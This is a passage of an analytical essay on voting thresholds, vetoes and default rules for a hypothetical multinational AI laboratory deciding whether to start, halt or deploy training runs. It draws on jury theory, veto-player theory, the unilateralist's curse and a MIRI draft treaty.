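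A less extreme case is more realistic. Suppose the evaluation is right 90% of the time, and each government independently reads it correctly 75% of the time. Each government is then right 70% of the time, as before. But their votes can never provide more evidence than the evaluation, which gives odds of 9 to 1. Six votes out of nine give odds of 6.8 to 1, seven give 8.7 to 1, and all nine give just under 9 to 1. At a cost ratio of 10, six votes were enough when the votes were independent, but now even a unanimous vote is not.

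Requiring more votes would therefore add little protection, while more evaluations would add much more. If three evaluations are each right 90% of the time, make unrelated mistakes and all find the model safe, the odds that it is safe are 729 to 1. The evaluators would have to work separately and use different methods, since three teams that run the same flawed test will probably make the same mistake.

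### Voting against one's own evidence

The calculations also assume that each member votes according to its own evidence. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued in *Convicting the Innocent* (1998) that a rational juror might vote against their own evidence when conviction requires unanimity.

Their reasoning also applies to a laboratory that needs nine votes to deploy. Suppose a government's own tests look alarming. Its vote changes the result only if the other eight vote to deploy, so it should decide as if they will. If those eight are voting on their own evidence, there are eight favourable judgements against one, and the odds of safety are 377 to 1. The government should then vote to deploy unless the cost ratio is higher than that.

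But if every worried government reasons like this, eight votes for deployment no longer prove much. Feddersen and Pesendorfer look for an equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour in which nobody gains by acting differently. In this equilibrium, worried governments sometimes vote against their own evidence, just often enough that each is indifferent between voting for and against deployment.

With nine members, *p* = 0.7 and equal costs for the two errors, a worried member votes to deploy 77% of the time. The laboratory approves 20% of dangerous models and rejects 48% of safe ones. With honest votes under simple majority, it would make each mistake only 10% of the time. For juries with the same accuracy and equal costs, the formula in *Convicting the Innocent* implies that a three-member jury that must be unanimous convicts 14% of innocent defendants, and that this share rises towards 23% as the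 jury grows. Under majority rule, the share falls towards zero as the jury grows.

Requiring more votes to convict can sometimes make wrongful convictions more likely, as well as wrongful acquittals. This result is a problem for anyone who favours a high threshold because one error is worse than the other. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. His maxim makes it natural to require more votes for conviction, as *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg* explains, and to accept more wrongful acquittals in return.

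The danger for the laboratory depends on how much worse it is to wrongly deploy a model than to wrongly delay one. If wrongly deploying is 30 times as bad, worried members vote to deploy only 21% of the time under unanimity. The chance of approving a dangerous model is then 0.07%, almost forty times what it would be if everyone voted honestly, but still lower than the 0.43% under a threshold of seven. The main drawback is that the laboratory rejects 91% of safe models.

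Members have no reason to vote strategically if the threshold suits their shared cost ratio. Suppose the ratio is 30 and the threshold is seven votes. A member's vote is decisive when six others think the model safe and two think it dangerous. If the member's own evidence is worrying, the split becomes six to three and the odds that the model is safe are 12.7 to 1. These odds are below 30 to 1, so the member should vote no. If the evidence is favourable, the split becomes seven to two and the odds rise to 69 to 1, so the member should vote yes. Setting the threshold too high as a precaution gives worried members a reason to approve.

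### Talking before the vote

Jurors talk before they vote, and so would governments. Coughlan, in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, adds communication to the model and allows for a mistrial when the jury cannot agree. If jurors have similar enough standards, they can share what they know and then vote honestly, and unanimity can protect the innocent after all.

Suppose all nine members at the laboratory have a cost ratio of 30 and share their evidence with each other. If seven reports are favourable and two are alarming, every member wants to deploy. If six are favourable and three are alarming, none of them does. The voting threshold hardly matters in either case, because the members agree once they have shared their evidence.

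Members with different standards have a reason to lie about their evidence, even though they all want to avoid accidents. Suppose six of the nine members in the running example have favourable evidence about a run, while three, including member 9, have alarming evidence. If everyone is honest, only members 8 and 9 want to continue. But if member 9 claims that its evidence is favourable, the others believe the split is seven to two, and everyone except member 1 votes to continue.

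*Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty, and Voting Rules* (Austen-Smith and Feddersen, 2006) finds that under unanimity, members can be relied on to reveal everything in debate only if they all know that their preferences always coincide. Majority rule can sometimes produce full disclosure under weaker conditions. Feddersen said in an interview for *Judging the Jury Vote* (Chen, 2002) that unanimity "doesn't promote discussion as well as some people have thought."

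*Deliberating Collective Decisions*, by Chan, Lizzeri and colleagues, still gives a reason to favour high thresholds. In its model, a committee keeps collecting information until enough members vote for one of the options. Stricter voting rules lead to longer deliberation and more accurate decisions, and majority rule is more vulnerable to impatient members. At the laboratory, five impatient governments could end the testing of a new model under simple majority, but they would need two more votes under a threshold of seven. When the vote is on whether to halt a run, longer deliberation is an advantage only if the run stops while the members deliberate.

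### Experiments on strategic voting

Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey tested these predictions in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000). They put people in groups of three or six and gave each person private but unreliable information about which of two states was true. Groups decided by majority or by unanimity, and some took a straw vote first.

Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model predicts that, under unanimity, people who see evidence of innocence will still vote to convict 31% of the time in groups of three and 65% in groups of six, if their information is right 70% of the time and wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals are equally bad. In an experiment by Guarnaschelli and colleagues, between 30% and 50% of such people voted to convict, depending on the group, so individuals behaved roughly as predicted. But the model also predicts more wrongful convictions under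 unanimity than under majority rule, and the experiment found fewer. One likely reason is that a single vote to acquit, whether honest or mistaken, is enough to prevent a conviction.

Jacob Goeree and Leeat Yariv's *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation* (2011) compared simple majority, two-thirds and unanimity in groups whose members had either common or conflicting interests. Without discussion, the three rules produced clearly different results, much as theory predicts. Free discussion made the differences much smaller and improved decisions under every rule. People mostly told the truth about their information, even when their interests conflicted.

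These laboratory results are encouraging, but lying in an experiment gains people only a small sum of money, whereas a government might mislead the others to protect a leading company or to hide what its intelligence services know. Talking was also free in these experiments. When communication is costly, the differences between voting rules return, because only groups that need a consensus keep talking a great deal. Governments would face such costs because they would have to translate, declassify and check technical evidence.

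### When one member can act alone

In the jury model the group combines its members' judgements, but if any one member can act for the whole group, the member with the most extreme judgement decides. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that this leads to too many harmful actions even if everyone is unbiased and wants the common good. They call it the unilateralist's curse, after the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize.

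In Bostrom and colleagues' model, each person estimates a project's value with an unbiased random error and acts if the estimate is positive. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. One person then has a 16% chance of going ahead by mistake, but the chance that at least one person does so is about 50% in a group of four and 79% in a group of nine. The decision to release a model's weights would work this way if each member of the laboratory held a copy. Bostrom and colleagues give a similar case from the 1970s, when perhaps four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb works and all kept it secret, until a magazine pieced the mechanism together and published it.

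The curse also applies when any one member can stop a project. The decision then depends on the most pessimistic member's estimate, so the group stops too many good projects. Suppose a run has a true value of +1 and members' estimates have the same errors as before. The chance that someone halts it by mistake is 79%.

A stop threshold of three votes wrongly halts the run 16% of the time, and a threshold of five only 0.7%. A threshold of three would still almost always stop a run with a value of −1, since at least seven of the nine members would have to misjudge the run for it to continue. In this model, a threshold of three therefore gives most of the protection of an individual veto with far fewer false alarms.

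Repeated votes make it more likely that a good run is wrongly stopped. If members reconsider the run every month and make new, independent errors each time, it has a 12% chance of surviving a year when three votes are enough to stop it, and a 92% chance when five are needed. Governments' errors would probably persist from month to month, which makes repetition less harmful, but a treaty that allows frequent halt votes should still not base its threshold on the error rate for a single vote.

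Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people who could act or block alone become less willing to do so. They might share their evidence first, defer to the group, or ask how much weight their estimate would deserve if it were the most extreme one. If good and bad projects are equally common in the model, each of two people should act only when their estimate exceeds 0.54, and each of four only when it exceeds 1.

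The last of these remedies uses the same reasoning as a strategic juror, who considers what the others must believe if one vote is to decide the outcome. A member with a sole veto over a run should therefore give less weight to its own alarm. But it may reasonably refuse if it has information that the others lack and that it cannot share.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks institutions often already deal with the problem. For example, a researcher who finds a promising but possibly harmful drug molecule should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to detect side effects. He considers the curse most important for small risks of extreme harm, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, and places future AI in all three groups. A joint laboratory would be an institution of the kind he describes if no member could act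 outside it.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* is more critical, and points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle. People who acted against general opinion have also done much good, and a rule that discouraged them all would have prevented some of it. The objection is weaker for releasing a model's weights, where a mistake is permanent, than for experiments that others can correct.

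### Honest disagreement and conflicts of interest

All of these models assume members want the same outcome, or at least care about the same errors, but states often don't. Bostrom and colleagues note that some vetoes in the United Nations Security Council presumably reflect national interests, while others may reflect an honest estimate of what would serve the common good. The United States defended its 2011 veto of a resolution on Israeli settlements by saying the text would obstruct peace talks. An outsider can't easily tell which kind this was, because governments defend both in the same way.

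The difference greatly affects how much evidence of safety a vote provides. Suppose four of the nine members will vote for any deployment because their companies profit from it, and the other five judge honestly and are right 70% of the time. If seven members vote in favour, three of the honest members support deployment and two oppose it, so the odds that it is safe are 2.3 to 1. If all nine members were honest and equally accurate, the same vote would give odds of 69 to 1. The divided laboratory would need a unanimous vote to reach those odds. Conflicts of interest on one side can therefore justify a higher threshold for starting, apart from any harm an accident would cause.

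Members with an interest in stopping runs have the opposite effect. If three members vote to stop every run because they hope to catch up with the joint project, a stop threshold of three halts everything, and their votes contain no information about danger. Raising the threshold to six would also require votes from three of the six honest members, so a halt would again depend partly on the evidence. But if the three no longer wanted delay and didn't vote to stop, all six honest members would have to vote to stop a dangerous run.

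The laboratory could try to separate the two kinds of disagreement before each vote by asking technical experts from each country for independent, secret risk estimates and asking each government how much risk it would accept. If the estimates differed, more testing might narrow the gap. If the estimates agreed and the governments still voted differently, the dispute would be about values or interests, which more testing cannot settle. Governments could pressure their experts, and a government with something to hide would have a strong reason to.

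## Veto players and the range of decisions that can pass

When governments disagree about how much risk to accept, the voting thresholds determine which changes can pass. Most votes in the nine-member example so far have had two possible results, a run or no run. But the members of a laboratory could also vote to raise or lower a limit on the size of runs or the extent of deployment. The political scientist George Tsebelis developed a theory of how easily a group can move away from the status quo in such choices.

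### Individual and collective veto players

*Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis, 1995) defines a veto player as an individual or collective actor whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. Counting veto players let Tsebelis compare countries that political scientists usually put in separate categories, such as presidential and parliamentary systems. A new law in Greece needs the agreement of Parliament, a single collective veto player. A new law in the United States needs the agreement of the House, the Senate and the president, unless two thirds of each chamber override the president.

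Whether the members of a body are veto players depends on the coalitions they form. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, imagines a parliament of five parties with a fifth of the seats each. If any three parties can make a majority, no party is indispensable and the parliament is a single veto player. If the same three parties always govern together, each of them has to agree to every change, so there are three veto players and fewer changes can pass. Similarly, if members 5 to 9 of the laboratory always voted as a bloc under simple majority, any one of them could stop a change.

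Tsebelis measures how much scope there is for change by the winset, the set of outcomes that the required coalition prefers to the status quo. More proposals could pass when the winset is larger, and none can when it is empty. The core is the set of outcomes that no sufficient coalition can replace, so any status quo inside it has an empty winset.

His example of a growing winset comes from the European Union. An informal agreement had made unanimity the norm in the Council of Ministers, so every government was a veto player. The Single European Act of 1987 introduced qualified majority voting (a form of supermajority), and hundreds of new laws completed the single market within five years. But the governments had also just committed to completing the market, so the voting rule may not have been the only cause.

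### Nine members on a scale

Suppose each of the laboratory's nine members has an ideal point, the level of permitted AI activity that member most prefers. Member 1's is 1, member 2's is 2, and so on up to 9, and everyone prefers levels closer to their own point. Raising the level takes *qS* votes and lowering it takes *qT*.

Every member whose ideal point is above the present level supports a small increase. An increase can therefore pass only if the present level is below the (*n* − *qS* + 1)th lowest ideal point, which belongs to the raising pivot. If raising takes seven votes, the pivot is member 3, who has the third lowest ideal point. A decrease can pass only if the present level is above the *qT*-th lowest ideal point, which belongs to the lowering pivot. The core runs from the raising pivot's ideal point up to the lowering pivot's.

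| Votes to raise, votes to lower | Raising pivot | Lowering pivot | Core |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) | Member 5 | Member 5 | 5 only |
| (9, 9) | Member 1 | Member 9 | 1 to 9 |
| (7, 7) | Member 3 | Member 7 | 3 to 7 |
| (7, 5) | Member 3 | Member 5 | 3 to 5 |
| (7, 3) | Member 3 | Member 3 | 3 only |
| (6, 2) | Member 4 | Member 2 | None |

Under (7, 7), a level of 6 stays in place even though five members want less activity. If lowering the level takes only five votes, the top of the core drops to 5, and if it takes three, the top drops to 3. Under (6, 2), no level is secure. At level 3, for example, six members can vote to go up to 4 and two can vote to go down to 2. A core exists only if *n* − *qS* + 1 is no greater than *qT*, so the thresholds must add up to at least *n* + 1. This is the same condition that prevented members from repeatedly starting and stopping a run.

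The core shows which levels can last, but not which level a successful proposal will set. Suppose the level is 1 and raising it takes seven votes. Member 3 prefers anything between 1 and 5 to the present level, because its ideal point, 3, is equally far from both. The winset therefore runs from 1 to 5, and whoever drafts the proposal can choose a level within that range.

A proposal for 4.9 passes. Under (7, 7) or (7, 5), that level is in the core, so it stays, although member 3 and the two more cautious members would have preferred 3. Under (7, 3), those three can vote to lower it again. Member 3 is then the pivot in both directions, so every change that passes moves the level closer to 3. A low threshold for reducing activity therefore also lets the cautious members correct a proposal that raised the level too far.

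### Number, distance and cohesion

Adding a veto player can never widen the range of possible changes, and whether it narrows that range depends on where the new player stands. If two governments with ideal points of 2 and 3 must both agree to every change, the core, meaning the set of policies they cannot agree to change, runs from 2 to 3. If their ideal points are 2 and 8, it runs from 2 to 8. Giving a veto to a third government at 5 would then make no difference, because that government prefers any change that the other two both prefer. Tsebelis says the other two "absorb" the third.

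He proves this absorption rule for any number of issues. Suppose all the existing veto players prefer some outcome X to the status quo but a new one does not. The players who prefer X are those on X's side of a boundary halfway between X and the status quo, at right angles to the line joining them. The existing veto players are all on that side and the new one is not, so the new one cannot lie within the range of the others.

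In France, for example, the president's power to refuse to sign government decrees matters little when the president belongs to the parliamentary majority. When President Mitterrand faced a right-wing majority, he refused to sign, and the majority had to pass the same measures as ordinary laws, which he couldn't block.

In the laboratory, a personal veto for member 5 would change nothing under (7, 7), because its ideal point is already within the core. A veto for member 9 would stretch the core from 3–7 to 3–9. Supermajority rules give extreme members less influence than unanimity does. If member 9 became bolder and its ideal point moved to 20, the core under unanimity would run from 1 to 20, while the core under (7, 7) would still be 3–7.

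A collective veto player is more cohesive when its members' positions are more similar. In a 1995 paper, Tsebelis predicts that change becomes harder as each veto player becomes more cohesive. When a legislature votes on several issues at once, disagreement among its members allows majorities to form for changes that a single person holding its central position would reject. Tsebelis uses this to explain why President Clinton's ambitious healthcare plan failed while small changes later passed.

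In the one-dimensional example, a supermajority rule has the opposite effect. If the nine ideal points were half as far apart, the core under (7, 7) would be two units long instead of four, so change would be easier in a more cohesive laboratory. Under (7, 3), the core would be a single point however far apart the ideal points were.

### A veto in both directions

Now suppose the laboratory uses (7, 3) but also gives member 8 a veto over every change. Raising the level is no harder than before, because member 8 supports any increase that seven members would pass. Lowering it now requires member 8's consent, which it would give only if the level was above 8. The core therefore grows from the single point 3 to the range from 3 to 8. If the laboratory took over existing projects at a level of 7, six members might want to cut back but be unable to, even though the treaty requires only three votes.

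If member 8's veto applied only to increases, the core would still be 3. If member 1 instead held a veto in both directions, the core would run from 1 to 3, so activity could stay lower than (7, 3) alone would allow. If a treaty gives some governments a general veto, how cautious it is therefore depends on who those governments are and what they want at the time.

### Who could cancel a pause in the MIRI draft?

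A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, contains a veto of this general kind. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) sets out the treaty. A coalition led by the United States and China would stop everyone from moving towards superintelligence (AI far better than people at all intellectual tasks), without creating a joint laboratory. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and supervise those between 10^22 and 10^24.

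Before a supervised run could begin, American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve it in writing. Either could refuse or demand changes. The coalition's technical body would monitor the run and could order a pause, without either government's approval, if it found worrying abilities or behaviour. The pause would last until the body considered it safe to continue.

But the United States and China would also be the first members of an Executive Council, and the draft lets each council member veto the technical body's decisions, with no exception for pauses. Read literally, the draft would let one government cancel a pause by itself, and the government most likely to do so would be the one whose own run it had stopped.

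Suppose the technical body wants to halt a run once its estimated risk reaches 3%, one council member at 4%, and the other at 6%. Both members have to approve a start, so no run can begin at 4% or above. If nobody can veto a pause, a run that becomes more dangerous stops at 3%. If either member can veto a pause, the member with the 6% limit can keep the run going until the estimate reaches 6%. A run with a 5% risk could then continue but could not have started, which is the kind of gap that (7, 5) produced.

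A lawyer could argue for a narrower reading. The draft explicitly mentions the council's veto where it lets the technical body exempt certain activities from the training limits, but the provision on pauses contains no such reminder, and the difference could be deliberate. However, the notes attached to the draft count against this reading. In them, Scher and colleagues praise the technical body's ability to decide quickly but add that its decisions "must survive being vetoed by any Executive Council member", and a pause is the most obvious example of a decision that has to be quick.

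The same veto can favour caution. A member could use it to refuse an exemption for a large run. The draft also requires a government that discovers an unauthorised run above the limits to halt it, and a member could keep the run halted by vetoing the technical body's approval to resume. A veto preserves the status quo, so it helps cautious governments when the technical body wants to permit something but hurts them when the body wants to stop something.

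A cancelled pause might do limited harm under this agreement, because the largest runs would already be illegal. Scher and colleagues set the limit at 10^24 operations, below the level at which they expect current methods to produce dangerous systems. The same clause would be much more serious in a joint laboratory that trained the world's most capable models.

The drafters could restrict the veto to decisions that permit more activity, and let a pause stand until the technical body lifted it or both governments voted to overrule it. A mistaken pause would then be harder to correct. A government whose run had stopped might suspect the technical staff of helping its rival. Either country could also refuse to sign without a veto that covered pauses. It would be best to settle the veto's scope before the treaty took effect, because amendments would need the consent of every council member, including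 any that hoped to use the veto.

### From fifteen votes to two vetoes

*Article III* of an earlier version of the treaty described a council of fifteen members with one vote each. Five seats belonged to the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and the other ten were elected. Most decisions needed a simple majority, but appointing or dismissing the head of the technical staff took two thirds. No member had an individual veto, so a council vote to cancel a pause would have needed a majority, which was eight votes with everyone present and perhaps six if only the quorum of ten attended.

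In Tsebelis's terms, the drafters replaced one collective veto player with two individual ones. On a single scale, fifteen governments that decide by simple majority have a core of one point, the eighth government's ideal point. If two governments must agree, the core includes every point from one's ideal point to the other's. If the United States and China had very different views on acceptable risk, the smaller council would find it harder to change anything in either direction.

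MIRI's later publications do not change the arrangement. The *Summary* of May 2026 repeats the rules on joint approval, pauses and vetoes without an exception. Scher and colleagues' conference version, published in July 2026, refers readers to the full report for the treaty text and argues that the agreement will be most flexible if few parties have to approve changes.

This is true of governments at the extremes. But by the absorption rule, a government positioned between the United States and China could have a veto without ruling out any more changes, though each extra negotiator would probably slow negotiations. Scher and colleagues have a stronger argument from political realism, because the two countries lead in AI, no agreement could work without them, and neither would easily accept a rule that let eight other governments outvote it.

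### How well the theory predicts

*Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis* (Ganghof 2003) reviews tests of the theory. Studies of Italian legislation, German public spending, and taxes, budgets and labour laws in several countries all reported support for the theory's main claims. Ganghof doubts that the tests were as convincing as they looked.

Tsebelis's own study counted important labour laws in European democracies and compared governments by the ideological distance between their parties. The most diverse government passed about one labour law fewer, on average, than a single-party government. The effect was statistically significant only when the analysis included four unusual governments, in Belgium, Sweden, Greece and the United Kingdom. Three of them had been in office for a very long time, which gave them more time to pass laws.

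The measure of distance has a deeper problem. It relied mainly on experts' ratings of parties on a general left–right scale, which are a poor guide to what a party wants from a particular labour law. Ganghof argues that if the test had failed, researchers would probably have blamed the ratings instead of rejecting the theory, so a success is only weak evidence for it. He suggests treating the theory as a framework that needs further assumptions before anyone can test it.

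Preferences can also change, and if everyone's move in the same direction, the number of veto players may hardly matter. After the United States cut its tax rates in 1986, Hallerberg and Basinger found that countries with more than one veto player made smaller cuts than those with only one. Yet Australia made large cuts under a Labor government that had no general wish to cut taxes for the rich, and it had a second veto player, the Senate, which Tsebelis had overlooked. Ganghof thinks that finance ministers everywhere had changed their minds about the effects of high tax rates.

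An alarming incident could have a similar effect on the laboratory. If it led every member to halve its preferred level of activity, the core under (7, 7) would move from 3–7 to 1.5–3.5, and the members could lower a level of 6, which they could not have changed before. The theory can therefore overstate how hard it will be for a group to change course after a shock. But governments with companies at stake might change their minds more slowly than the others, and a few of them could block a reduction.

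### Which actors count, and how they behave

Researchers also have to decide who the veto players are. Ganghof warns that researchers who are free to split or combine actors after the fact can nearly always find an explanation that fits. When the powerful British government made concessions on pension reform, for example, one researcher preserved the veto explanation by dividing the executive into separate players. Statistical studies have used many different lists, with between two and ten types of veto player, so at least one list is likely to match the data by chance.

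The same difficulty would arise with the laboratory's members. The United States has one vote in the nine-member example, but its president, Congress and courts might each be able to block a policy that the vote required. A technical board is also hard to classify. Tsebelis expects courts to make little difference when political parties choose the judges, because the parties will pick judges with views within their own range. Ganghof replies that appointees may share the parties' goals and still reach different conclusions. For example, German parties and judges both believe in taxing different kinds of income equally, but the parties weigh this against the budget and the next election, while the constitutional court has to consider what is legally defensible. The court has become an important veto player on tax. Scientists appointed by the nine governments might likewise object to a run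 that all nine wanted.

Actors with the same formal veto may also use it differently. Tsebelis assumes that a veto player accepts any proposal that is even slightly better for it than the status quo. Ganghof points out that an opposition party may refuse such a proposal because voters will give the government the credit. His "sacrifice ratio" is the distance from an actor's ideal point to the furthest outcome it will accept, divided by the distance from that point to the status quo. Suppose the status quo is level 1, two units below member 3's ideal point of 3. With a ratio of 1, member 3 accepts anything between 1 and 5. With a ratio of 0.6, it accepts only levels within 1.2 units of its ideal point, from 1.8 to 4.2.

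The core, the set of policies that no proposal can defeat, is a poor guide to what will pass, because a government that fears looking weak at home might demand a large gain before agreeing with a rival, and a small member that depends on a powerful ally might vote for changes it mildly dislikes. Tsebelis's predictions also assume that there are no side payments and that actors care about all issues equally, so an offer of computing time could get a proposal through where the theory predicts deadlock. Hellman's study of the former communist economies even found that reforms went further when more parties were in government.

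Tsebelis notes that whether people want stability depends on whether they like the status quo, and he does not claim that stability is good in itself. A wide core reassures a cautious government while activity is low, but if a run turns dangerous, the same core makes it hard to vote to stop the run. He also expects deadlock to move decisions elsewhere, since judges and officials may make policy themselves when legislators cannot act. If the laboratory's members could not agree to halt a run, its engineers or the government hosting the data centre might shut it down without a vote.

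## What happens when no decision is reached

If no change gets enough votes, the treaty's reversion point, or default outcome, determines what happens to the run. A supermajority rule makes any default harder to change, so the members should choose the default as carefully as the threshold.

### Three clauses for one run

Suppose every decision about a run under way takes seven of the nine votes. The treaty could contain one of these clauses:

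- Continuation: the run goes on unless seven members vote to stop it.
- Renewal: the run ends at each checkpoint unless seven members vote to renew it.
- Freeze: the run stops at each checkpoint, but the laboratory keeps the weights and the hardware. Seven votes resume the run, and seven votes close it down for good.

If five members support the run and four oppose it, neither side has seven votes. As in the earlier example of the thirty-day permit, the run goes on under the continuation clause and ends under the renewal clause. Under the freeze clause, the computers stand idle. The results are the same if one supporter changes sides, so that five members oppose the run.

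| Members who want the run | Continuation | Renewal | Freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 to 9 | Runs | Runs | Resumes |
| 3 to 6 | Runs | Ends | Stays frozen |
| 0 to 2 | Ends | Ends | Closes down |

If each member were equally likely to support or oppose the run, independently of the others, 82% of results would fall in the middle row, where the clause alone determines the outcome. If six votes were required, 49% would.

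Existing institutions use both continuation and renewal. Dziuda and Loeper's *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo* (2011) points out that more than half of the US federal budget continues each year unless Congress changes it, while about a third falls to zero unless Congress votes for it. The whaling moratorium stays in force until a large majority lifts it, and the UN's "snapback" procedure restored sanctions on Iran unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

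The renewal clause gives three opponents the same power as a stop threshold of three, but only at checkpoints. It also makes enforcement easier, because permission to train has expired and the three do not have to order the other six to stop. But if a model becomes dangerous on the second day of a thirty-day permit, the members still need some way to halt it at once.

A freeze lets the members collect evidence before choosing whether to resume the run or close it down, but it can't keep both options open forever. Someone has to pay for the idle hardware and guard the weights against theft, and the chips become outdated. If the treaty ends the freeze after ninety days, it must also specify whether the run resumes or closes down if the members still haven't decided.

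The reversion point also affects how much the drafter of a proposal can demand, because members accept less favorable terms when the proposal's failure would leave them worse off.

### A status quo that moves

By the third month of a run, the model is more capable than it was in the first, perhaps in ways that nobody expected when the members approved the run. Under a continuation clause, which lets the run go on if the members reach no decision, the seven-vote requirement may then protect the training of a dangerous system rather than an ordinary experiment.

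Spending changes the vote too, even if every government correctly ignores money it cannot recover. Suppose member 1 values the finished model at 1 unit after allowing for the risk, member 2 at 2 units, and so on up to member 9, and each member's share of the cost is 2.5 units. Members 3 to 9 support the run, so it starts. Halfway through, tests reveal a problem that lowers every valuation by 1. Only six members would have supported the run if they had known this at the start. But each member now has only 1.25 units left to pay, which is less than the 2 units of value member 3 still expects. Seven members therefore vote to continue, so the run goes on even under a renewal clause.

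Rivals also keep working during a freeze. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a post by StanislavKrym (2026), quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, calling a six-week delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A laboratory that loses little in the first week of a freeze could therefore lose its lead by the tenth.

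Restarting may be expensive if staff have left or the laboratory has given the computers to other projects, and new safety requirements can add to the cost. After a security failure in July 2026, OpenAI had to rebuild parts of its research systems and check the paused work piece by piece before resuming it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays to frontier research". Governments that expect such costs will vote against a short halt more readily than the risk alone would justify.

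A fixed limit on computing power can become looser without any vote. Scher and colleagues expect models trained at the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 operations to become more capable as algorithms and data improve. If efficiency tripled each year, then after two years a run at the limit would achieve what took 9 × 10^24 operations when the treaty began. That is more than twice their estimate for DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model of early 2025. The draft also restricts research on better algorithms, which would slow this drift if the restrictions worked. But a member that vetoed a lower limit would keep the number fixed while the models allowed under it became more dangerous.

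### When today's decision becomes tomorrow's default

Under a continuation clause, each vote also sets the starting point for the next one. Economists call this starting point an endogenous status quo because the voters' own decisions produce it. David Baron began the formal study of the subject in 1996 by modelling a majority-rule legislature in which each programme stays in force until members replace it.

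Bucovetsky (2003), in *The optimal majority with an endogenous status quo*, applied Baron's voting procedure to supermajorities. When voters look ahead, the first policy proposed is never defeated later, so the outcome depends heavily on who proposes first. If the voters' positions are symmetrically distributed, a higher threshold spreads the possible first policies further apart without changing their average. A risk-averse government would therefore have a reason to prefer a lower threshold.

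Baron assumes that legislators' preferences are fixed. Dziuda and Loeper let them change, which suits a laboratory where new test results arrive every month. In their basic model, two players choose repeatedly between two policies, and the policy in force changes only if both agree. For example, liberals and conservatives may both want more public spending in a recession, but the conservatives may still refuse an increase because they expect the liberals to block any cut once the economy recovers. In a boom, the liberals may refuse a cut because they expect the conservatives to block any increase in the next recession.

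Each player therefore votes for the policy it would like to have as the status quo, unless the other policy is better today by more than some cut-off. The status quo affects the outcome only when the two players disagree, so each player's choice of status quo depends on what it will want in those cases. Two governments that both usually favour a run can still defend opposite positions, because one will be keener on the run than the other when they disagree.

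If each player expects the other to defend its favourite status quo, disagreement becomes more likely, which makes the status quo more valuable and raises both cut-offs again. In the version published in 2016, Dziuda and Loeper report that this can end in complete gridlock, even between players with almost identical preferences, if they are patient enough.

### A two-month example

Here is a small version for the laboratory, with made-up numbers. Starting or restarting a run takes seven votes, halting it takes five, and decisions last until the members change them. This month's tests are worrying, and members 1 to 5 would rather halt for the month. Running would leave member 5 one unit worse off than halting.

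Next month's results have a one-quarter chance of being reassuring, a one-quarter chance of being alarming, and a one-half chance of being mixed. Everyone will want to run if the results are reassuring and to stop if they are alarming. If the results are mixed, members 5 to 9 will want to run, so the current state will continue under (7, 5). Running will be worth four units to member 5 in that case.

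This month's vote therefore affects next month only if the results are mixed. For member 5, having the run under way is thus worth ½ × 4 = 2 units in expectation, compared with the one unit it loses this month if the run continues. It votes against the halt, which fails by one vote even though five governments think halting is right for now. Member 5 would support a halt only if it lost more than two units from running this month.

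In a longer series of votes, member 3 would reason the same way in reverse. Once a run had stopped, member 3 might vote against a restart that it favoured at the time, because it feared it could not stop the run later. If this reluctance raised the chance of a deadlock next month from one half to three quarters, with the same four units at stake, member 5's cut-off would rise from two units to three.

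Under simple majority rule, the problem disappears. Member 5 would risk nothing by halting now, because the five supporters could restart the run themselves if the results were mixed. Dziuda and Loeper prove more generally that the distortion vanishes when the same member is pivotal in both directions.

### Cautious rules that produce the opposite result

Making it easier to halt than to start can even make halts rarer. Dziuda and Loeper show this with three players and a rule that favours one of two policies. Any two players can adopt the favoured policy, which corresponds to a halt, but all three must agree to abandon it. In their numerical example, the other policy is in force 69% of the time under simple majority. The biased rule would reduce that share to 55% if players voted only on present merits, but it raises the share to 99.96% because they look ahead.

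In the laboratory, the favoured policy would be to keep runs off. Starting a run takes seven votes and stopping one takes five, so member 3 is pivotal for starting and member 5 for stopping. This creates a danger that runs will continue when they should be halted, because member 5 knows that restarting will be much harder and so votes to halt only in the worst cases.

The numbers in the example are extreme, and the reversal occurs only if the two pivotal players lean far enough in opposite directions. The model also leaves out side payments. Dziuda and Loeper offer a US budget rule as a possible real example, though it does not test the theory. The rule makes increasing the deficit harder than reducing it, which may discourage legislators from cutting spending they could not easily restore.

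*Voting Rules in a Changing Environment* (Loeper and Dziuda, 2014) finds that the distortions grow when a voting rule requires more members to agree and when conditions are more volatile. Conditions in frontier training are volatile because one test result can change most governments' opinions within days.

The pair (7, 3) avoids the trap because every split of votes has exactly one result. Next month's outcome therefore doesn't depend on whether the run is on or off today, and nobody gains by defending the present state. Dziuda and Loeper's formal conditions exclude thresholds below one half, but this argument relies only on the arithmetic. It assumes that all members vote and that a halted run can restart with little lost work. If a halt destroys work that takes months to repeat, it affects later months under any thresholds.

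### Temporary halts and expiry dates

Members can also break the link between votes by fixing the default in advance. In the two-month example, suppose the treaty allows only one-month halts, after which the run resumes unless the members vote for another. Member 5 can now support the halt without risking that it will continue in next month's mixed case, so the motion passes with five votes. The cautious members get a month of safety that they could not have won by proposing an indefinite halt, but the run resumes in the mixed case.

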